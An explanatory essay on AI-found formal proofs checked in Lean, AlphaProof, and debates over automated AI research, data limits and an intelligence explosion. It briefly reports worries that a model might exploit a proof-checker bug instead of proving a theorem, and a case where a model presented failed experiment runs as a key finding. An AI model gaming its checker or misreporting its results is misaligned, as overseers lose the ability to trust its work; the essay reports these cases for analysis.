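In the experiments where models set their own problems, the judge was usually another model or a majority vote, and it tended to become less reliable as the problems got harder. Mathematicians have a better option in formal proofs, which spell out every step in a language that a computer can check. The check works equally well on a proof that no person could have found. In October and November 2026, AI models produced formal proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and in one case since 1859.

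### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked.

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic or from something already proved. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, an author can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrite 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and conclude that the sum is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that a proved rule allows the rewriting and that the last line matches the definition of "even". If the author had written 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel would have rejected the proof.

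The kernel can check a proof without being able to find one. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and an author could plausibly try ten different moves at each one. The author then has 10²⁰ possible sequences to search, but the kernel only has to check the 20 steps of the sequence submitted. A simple checker can therefore verify the work of a much more capable author. This is a large advantage over asking a language model to grade answers, because Song and colleagues found that grading an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it.

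A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen a model do this without being asked to. Lean's users guard against such bugs by running several independently written checkers on the same proof. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

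The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code did not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. So somebody has to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

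### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned from Lean much as AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess. The developers first trained a 3-billion-parameter network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. A language model translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, producing many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

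AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements. At each point, the network suggested next steps and estimated how much work remained. Lean carried out the steps and reported what was still unproved, and a tree search chose which line to pursue. Every proof that Lean accepted became training data, so the network's suggestions improved and later searches could reach harder proofs. Translation errors did little harm, because a statement that differs from the original problem can still be good practice.

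For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again before answering. It generated huge numbers of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them using the same process. Even if AlphaProof always failed on the original problem, it might solve some of the variants, and what it learned from them could help it solve the original.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The contestants had nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single one.

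AlphaProof therefore improved by learning from its own proofs, but people had already solved every problem in that competition. The proofs of 2026 resolved problems that people had not yet solved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states that every value of s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by at most about

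√x × ln x / 8π

There are some 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this bound limits the error there to about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version of it, which he had found with the company's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work for the real one. He says Claude then supplied most of the technical ideas and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

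Alpöge gives one example of Claude's suggestions for other mathematicians. Stepanov had proved a related result, about polynomials instead of whole numbers, using functions that vanish many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. The new proof imitates it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain about √X links long when counting primes up to X. Alpöge says that tens of suggestions like this one left him in awe. He also says he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof relies on and released the proof before he fully understood it.

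Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. A version in ordinary mathematical prose was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it was too unreadable to post.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and users certified the proof the next day. The statement was easy to trust because it was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers, nanoda, finished in under 28 minutes.

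People have found the proof much harder to follow than to check, and mathematicians knew the theorem was true before any of them could fully explain why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks, found no error, and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that the Lean code proves but the guide did not.

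### The local smoothing conjecture

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at their peak. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof for every dimension. OpenAI had obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

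The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in each direction. People did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. According to OpenAI, the main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation that its model constructed.

### What the proofs can teach another model

These results show that a model can write a proof that no human had written or could readily have written. The proof's length of 17 million lines is poor evidence of this by itself, because Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines on 25 November, as Rubinstein reports. Stronger evidence is that generations of mathematicians had failed to find any proof. Because Alpöge guided Claude, it is hard to say how much of the work Claude could have done alone, but OpenAI credits the local smoothing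 proof to its models.

A base model that only imitated its sources would have been very unlikely to produce either proof. But both theorems follow from axioms that people wrote down long ago, so the models, like AlphaZero, worked out what existing information implied.

There is also good evidence that machine-written proofs can serve as training data. AlphaProof trained on proofs its own search had found and went on to prove harder statements. Those proofs were within human ability, but the method does not require this, because Lean checks every proof by the same rules.

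A model can also use another model's proof without training on it. Alpöge says he recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method in an argument from OpenAI's mathematical results, and he used the method in his own work with Claude. If a model can read a proof while working on a new problem, knowledge can build up between training runs, as it does in the human scientific literature.

The amount of text is tiny compared with what Dearnaley had in mind. If each line of Lean is about 15 tokens, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains about 250 million tokens and the short version about a million. It would take more than a million proofs as long as the original to match the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Epoch AI estimates exist. Developers might need far less, since a model can learn from rewards on its own attempts. But a famous conjecture gives a model only one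 problem to practise on, and AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements.

Training on such proofs is much less certain to make a successor more capable in general. AlphaProof got better at proving theorems in Lean, which was all it was built to do. In the *Absolute Zero* experiments, practice on programs did make models better at mathematics, but the two subjects are closely related.

To test directly whether the new proofs help a model outside mathematics, researchers could train two copies of it, one with the proofs and one without, and compare their work in other fields. Neither of the 2026 proofs came with such a comparison. Practice at long proofs might teach a model to notice its own mistakes or keep track of a complicated plan, which could help in many fields. It would not teach the model what a patient's symptoms mean or which of several experiments is worth running.

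### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI has tested models on this looser kind of work, using tasks from its own research and operations. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

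A model can draw the wrong conclusion from its results when no program can check it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code had run and the numbers were real, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

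In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, some of them released in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Again, none reached the employee standard on any task. When doing research, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

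The comparison is not quite fair, because a published proof is the best result of a search, while Epoch's scores are averages. In mathematics, Lean can identify a rare success, but in a research project without an automatic checker, somebody has to recognise the good idea. Alpöge also spent weeks steering Claude towards a promising approach, whereas Epoch was testing whether models could do the work without such help.

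Both sets of results fit the prediction in Dearnaley's postscript that AI mathematicians would arrive long before equally capable AI scientists. The proofs do not show whether training on checkable tasks can cover enough skills to sustain a fast takeoff, which he doubted. Epoch's scores fit less well with his expectation of slow progress elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, up from Fable 5.1's 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, the model improved considerably within weeks at work that no proof checker can grade.

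## Automated AI research and whether it runs short of data

AI models now do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Some of this work is easy to check. For example, a program can measure whether a change made a piece of training code faster. Other parts need judgement, such as choosing which experiment is worth running for a week on thousands of chips. If models became good at both, they might find training methods that let a successor learn more from existing text, so that progress would not require people to write vastly more. Tom Davidson argues that data shortages would delay a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, but would not prevent it.

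### How much of the research AI does

In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to the research institute GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* At this level, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

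The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from a month of work records, Slack messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

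The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes, and Claude itself supplies the ratings. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mainly measures how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Those hours don't measure research progress, because an agent can spend all night on an idea that fails. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although they had more computing power too. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks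 under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

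METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR updated its measurements in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

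Models' research judgement does seem to be improving, however. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a test based on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done. The best model available in November 2025 did better in 51% of comparisons, and the best in April 2026 did better in 64%. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, but this doesn't explain the improvement between models.

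### Whether the research is going faster

METR has also tried to estimate how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

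The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

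Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. If progress stayed at twice its old speed, every milestone would arrive in half the time, but there would be no explosion, which requires each improvement to speed up the next one further.

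### Training data from earlier models

None of these figures shows how much of a new model's training data came from earlier models. Nor do the three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained the final version of DeepSeek-R1 partly on about 600,000 solutions written by an earlier version and checked for correctness. For the leading American companies, there are only rough guesses about how much computing goes to generating data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites some that put the share at around 20%, which would mean billions of dollars at each company. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that developers have also used models for years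 to write code for the next generation of models.

### Why Davidson thinks quantity matters little

Davidson's September 2026 analysis for Forethought dates the start of an intelligence explosion to "AI-human parity", when a company's AIs working alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. He guesses that the AIs and humans together might supply ten times as much intellectual labour as the humans alone. If about half of research progress depends on such labour and the rest on computing, software would improve about three times as fast (√10), and AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is also about twofold, although Anthropic's staff still choose the research directions.

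Davidson expects the quantity of data to matter little after that, because software progress lets models reach the same ability with less computing and less data. Researchers can also test many ideas on the same dataset. In any case, a company with a fixed amount of computing could not keep multiplying its training text by ten.

A company could still get somewhat more out of its data by scoring the steps a model takes during reinforcement learning. A model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a single reward, so scoring them along the way would give it more to learn from in each task. Davidson thinks this might bring a one-time gain but could not drive an intelligence explosion for long.

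### Above the human-quality ceiling

Davidson worries more about data quality. He defines the human-quality ceiling as roughly the best data that developers can easily draw from human experts and the things people have built. Data close to this ceiling includes an expert's recording of how to design an experiment and a training task in which a model has to rebuild a complex piece of existing software. A good student's work is below the ceiling, and a superintelligence's work would be above it.

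So far, developers have improved their data mostly by filtering out poor text and paying experts to demonstrate their work, which moves the data towards this ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the experts, developers can't hire anyone more skilled to demonstrate the work.

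Developers would then have to make better data than any that exists. A model could think for a long time about each example so that its successor learns to reach the same answer quickly, or it could set tasks harder than any people have completed. Davidson is confident that this can work, because setting a hard task and checking the result is often easier than doing the task. People already build training tasks that they could not solve themselves, and the proofs of 2026 are examples of work above the ceiling. But he expects data to be harder to improve this way than by hiring experts, so progress would slow when AI passes the ceiling.

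A footnote in the Forethought analysis considers whether AI might instead progress faster than the trend suggests once data reaches the ceiling. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress already includes that slowdown, which would then end. Davidson leans towards a sudden slowdown because extracting good data from people is a different task from constructing it. He adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

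### Methods that nobody has written about

The other problem is that existing training data doesn't cover methods that haven't been invented yet. Language models can work with transformers because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about them. If an AI invents a successor to the transformer, there will be no such collection for it. AI might therefore reach human level at research with existing methods, then fall below it when working with the methods it has invented. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax".

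Humans also have to learn new methods, but they need fewer examples. Davidson estimates that a language model is trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. To teach the next model a new method, developers would therefore need a large and varied set of examples of the method in use, not just a few AI-written papers about it.

When AIs write training data about a new method, generating the tokens is a small part of the work. A billion tokens would be only one part in 15,000 of a 15-trillion-token training set. But useful text about a method describes what happens when somebody tries it in different settings, so the AIs would have to run experiments before they could write it.

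The rewriting experiments by Kotha and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the amount of data models need to learn, at least in some subjects. Davidson also points out that no human has ten years' experience with a new technique either. Once AIs learn efficiently, thousands of copies could practise one at the same time.

A reader of Davidson's analysis doubted that an explosion could get that far, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field by learning from the few results that exist. If this kind of learning is essential, progress may not accelerate without more computing power until AI needs about as little data as a person does. Davidson's answer depends on the number and speed of AIs making up for this weakness at first, with constant checking and testing in areas where AI has little data.

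Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the paradigm tax together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before it, because he thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, puts more weight on this problem. He told Transformer that the need for data would definitely slow an explosion, because a model needs data to master AI research.

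### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson's forecast depends on his claim that a lack of human data makes every stage of progress harder by about the same amount. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both stages take 50% longer, the first lasts six months and the second a month and a half, so the intelligence explosion is slower but still accelerates.

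More generally, suppose the first stage would take T months without any handicap, and each later stage would take 0.7 times as long as the one before. Let the handicap multiply the length of the first stage by h, and let it grow by a factor g at every stage after that. Stage n then takes

T × h × (0.7g)^(n−1)

months. If the handicap is constant, g is 1 and each stage still takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If it grows, the stages get shorter only when 0.7g is below 1, so g has to be below about 1.43. The table uses T = 4 and, where there is a handicap, h = 1.5.

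| Handicap | Months for each of the first five stages | Total for all stages, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 | 13.3 |
| Constant (g = 1) | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 20 |
| Growing slowly (g = 1.2) | 6, 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Growing at the threshold (g = 1.43) | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | no limit |
| Doubling (g = 2) | 6, 8.4, 11.8, 16.5, 23 | no limit |

A constant handicap of 50% makes the whole process 50% longer. If the handicap instead grows by 20% per stage (g = 1.2), progress still accelerates, but the process takes almost three times as long as it would without a handicap. Davidson's forecast that the total time will at most double therefore requires much more than continued acceleration. In this example, the handicap could grow by only about 11% per stage before the total time more than doubled.

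Dearnaley's k² calculation implies that if capability doubles at each stage, producing the next training set takes four times as much computation. With g = 4, each stage would take 2.8 times as long as the last. But his calculation assumes ever larger models trained on ever more text. In a software explosion, computing power grows little, so developers could not keep enlarging the models or the training sets. Producing the data would then take more computation only if each useful token required more reasoning, more discarded attempts or more experiments than before.

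### Whether good data gets more expensive

The best evidence for a constant handicap comes from tasks whose results can be checked exactly. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations to choose each move, both when it played at a beginner's level and when it was far stronger than any human, so a training position took about as much computation to produce at every level. The proof checker Lean also applies the same rules to every proof, however capable its author is.

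AI progress as a whole has not slowed either. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling came on top of that earlier acceleration. Over these years, developers used more of the available text and relied more on expensive expert data. If data was limiting progress more, other improvements more than made up for it.

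However, growth in the time needed to produce data can be hard to notice at first. Suppose that producing data takes up 20% of a four-month stage, in line with the guesses about computing, and takes 1.4 times as long at each new stage, while everything else takes 0.7 times as long. The stages then last 4.0, 3.4, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.8 months. Progress speeds up through the third stage and then slows down, although the time needed to produce data grows at the same rate throughout. Faster progress in 2026 therefore does not rule out a later slowdown caused by data.

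There is some evidence that the handicap could grow on tasks where answers can't be checked exactly. In the *R-Zero* experiments, the model's majority answers became less accurate as its questions got harder. To keep the data equally reliable, a developer would have had to spend more on checking it each round.

In AI research, a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but not whether a line of research will still look promising in a year. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a larger share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects these tasks to become the main bottlenecks. If they are also the tasks with the least reliable feedback, useful training data could become harder to obtain on average as automation proceeds. It is therefore reasonable to assume a constant handicap in research that experiments can score quickly, but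 there is little evidence for one in research that depends on judgement.

### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Forecasts of a software explosion usually start from past algorithmic progress, measured as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Davidson accepts that a large part of this fall may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, forecasters may have overestimated how much progress research alone can produce once human data runs out.

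The mistake could affect more than the length of each stage. Let ρ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/ρ) times as much effort as the last. It also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/ρ) / 2

With ρ = 2, this is 0.71, close to the 0.7 in the table. If half of the measured progress came from human data and that source stopped contributing, ρ and the factor would both be 1, so every stage would take as long as the last. The effect would be the same if the handicap had grown by 41% at each stage.

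This is an extreme case, because Davidson expects AIs to keep improving data above the ceiling. He is right to treat the handicap as constant if extra research effort keeps improving data at the same rate as before, but from a worse starting point. If the returns to that effort fall, ρ falls too, and the explosion could stop accelerating.

Researchers could measure the share of progress that comes from data by training models with old and new methods on both old and new datasets, then comparing all four combinations. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes this experiment, along with studies of how new methods perform at different scales.

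Limits on computing power are a separate problem from limits on data, and would remain even if a company had perfect training data for free. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses the objection that AI research requires large experiments, so more researchers would not help without more chips. Some new methods also work better in larger training runs, and Davidson grants that this could halve the returns to research and might well block an intelligence explosion.

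### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects self-improvement to continue without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect because several kinds of friction reduce the gains.

Automated research works best with a single score to improve, such as a model's loss on test data, but a good general model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. His best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together, and little training data captures that skill directly.

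He also expects additional agents to help less and less. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so ten thousand of them will repeat much of one another's work. Even with perfect variety, some steps have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes the effect. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

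1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents make research 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. Ten thousand make it almost 10 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of agents.

The maximum speedup depends on how long the indivisible 10% takes. If a better model did that part in half the time, the maximum would double to 20 times. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong reason to expect little from running more copies of the same model, but a much weaker reason to expect little from each new generation. Lambert's argument depends on models remaining poor at the judgement and coordination that delay the rest of the work. Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests some improvement in these skills, although METR's failed evaluation designs show that models still lack much of what is needed.

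Lambert's third friction is that people decide which projects receive computing power, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to an AI working alone. He considers this a fairly small effect. It could weaken if agents became better than people at choosing experiments, because a company that left those choices to staff would fall behind.

Anthropic partly answers Lambert. It argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. But it concedes that more computing and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, in which case progress could stall until somebody found a new approach.

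### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the assumption that stages would get shorter. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the recent pace has already taken exponentially more resources, so AI's help may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

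A simple calculation shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement a fifth as large, which leads to another a fifth as large again. One unit of progress then grows to

1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

units in total. With feedback of one tenth, the total is 1.11. The loop makes AI progress somewhat faster, but it would stop if people stopped contributing. Only when each improvement produces another at least as large can the process continue without them.

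If Naam is right that the feedback is too weak to overcome diminishing returns, data is not the deciding factor. Davidson's argument shows that an accelerating process keeps accelerating under a constant handicap, but not that a slowing process would start to accelerate. An earlier Forethought study, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, however, found the feedback strong enough.

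In his essay of 27 September 2026, Naam gave the lack of visible acceleration as part of his case, though he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, considerably weakens that part of his case. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power was also growing, and its researchers were still setting the direction, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop could sustain itself. A better test would be whether successive models keep shortening the time to the next improvement while the computing power available for research stays the same.

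## Real-world skills that no existing data records

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems are on course to take over AI research completely, with each model building a better successor. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he compares this to crossing a Rubicon into a future that almost nobody could forecast. If this happens, many people expect superintelligence in every other field to follow within about a year, from work done almost entirely inside data centres. Former GovAI researcher Tom Reed disagrees, arguing in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a model can't become good at most kinds of work without practising them, and that only the outside world can supply the practice.

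### Skills that need practice

Reed argues that AI models have uneven skills because they mostly become good at what developers give them the chance to practise. They outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, for example, but came nowhere close to doing a lawyer's job. He would expect their skills to improve together if they drew on a single general intelligence.

Much of that practice takes place in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. Reed cites a description by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure in a leading model. He sees no reason why automating AI research would suddenly make abilities spread more evenly.

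Practice in one subject can improve a model's performance in a closely related one, as practice with programs did for mathematics in *Absolute Zero*. But Reed has seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning in one subject helps with distant ones.

### Descriptions without the doing

For most work, the available text describes the job without recording how anyone did it. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. A biography of a president contains few of the decisions a president makes in a day, so predicting its next sentence is poor practice for making them. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He also gives the example of Dominion, a card game that Claude plays rather badly even though it writes persuasive strategy advice for it.

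Reed suggests imagining how well models would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. Even ten billion hours is a year's work for five million people. He thinks most occupations today are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency, the usual answer to a shortage of data, can't help where there is no relevant data, because even a method that learns ten thousand times as much from each example needs some examples to learn from.

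Zero is probably too low for most jobs, though. A medical student who has read the textbooks needs less time on the wards than one who hasn't, so descriptions can reduce the practice a learner needs even if they can't replace it. Tom Davidson also accepts that AI would come out of a software explosion without the specific skills of most jobs, but he disagrees about how much practice it would then need.

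### Methods that carry over to new subjects

In his Forethought analysis, Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. A physicist can't treat patients, but the same brain could have learned medicine instead.

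Automated researchers would therefore need to find a method that learns new jobs as quickly as people do, rather than master every job inside the data centre. Davidson suggests developing the method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. The researchers would keep revising it until it worked on unfamiliar tasks, including a few real-world ones. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna without any such testing, yet it also works for string theory.

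The human example is the strongest of these. AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear winner in every game it learned, and most jobs have neither. Transformers carried over to images and sound, but they needed a lot of data in each medium, so their success shows that a method can transfer but not that it can learn quickly.

Making today's models larger would not be enough either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses the Chinchilla formula to make this point. When a developer balances model size N and data D in the best way, the two reducible parts of the loss are related by

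A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so it could reach the same loss with less data. The saving is a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 8.5 with the published constants. Patel puts it at roughly ten, and estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. One of his readers objected, fairly, that people are terrible at predicting the next token, so loss is an odd scale on which to compare them with models. But the calculation does suggest that human-like learning would need a new method.

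Davidson expects automated researchers to find such a method through better training algorithms, models that learn more flexibly while they work, generated practice based on real examples, or a new approach. He admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise the right method unless, like evolution, they had a wide range of real problems to try it on. The disagreement depends on whether the methods that do best on unfamiliar digital tasks would also do best at nursing or negotiating, which researchers could measure.

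### Twenty hours at the wheel

Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts the figure at under 100. The same essay says Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours. If the total is five million, the cars needed 250,000 times as much practice as Patel's teenager.

That comparison leaves out everything the teenager learned before getting into the car. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and if all of them count as preparation, the ratio falls to about 54. Patel says the gap is still at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold after including those years. Even a thousandfold gap would require 93 million hours of driving, so he must be counting much more than Waymo's road tests, perhaps Tesla's customer cars or simulated driving.

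Evolution might also have given the teenager a head start. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1% or 2% of which codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome has no room for a trained network, so evolution more likely supplied the learning method and the goals that guide it. This helps Davidson's case because it suggests that a very efficient learning method could fit into a fairly small program, though it doesn't show how long it would take to find one.

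Davidson takes the teenager learning to drive as proof that fast learning is possible, and argues that an AI with a comparable method could learn a new physical skill from a small amount of real practice. Sceptics point to the slow progress of self-driving cars. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares self-driving with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of learning on the road can go.

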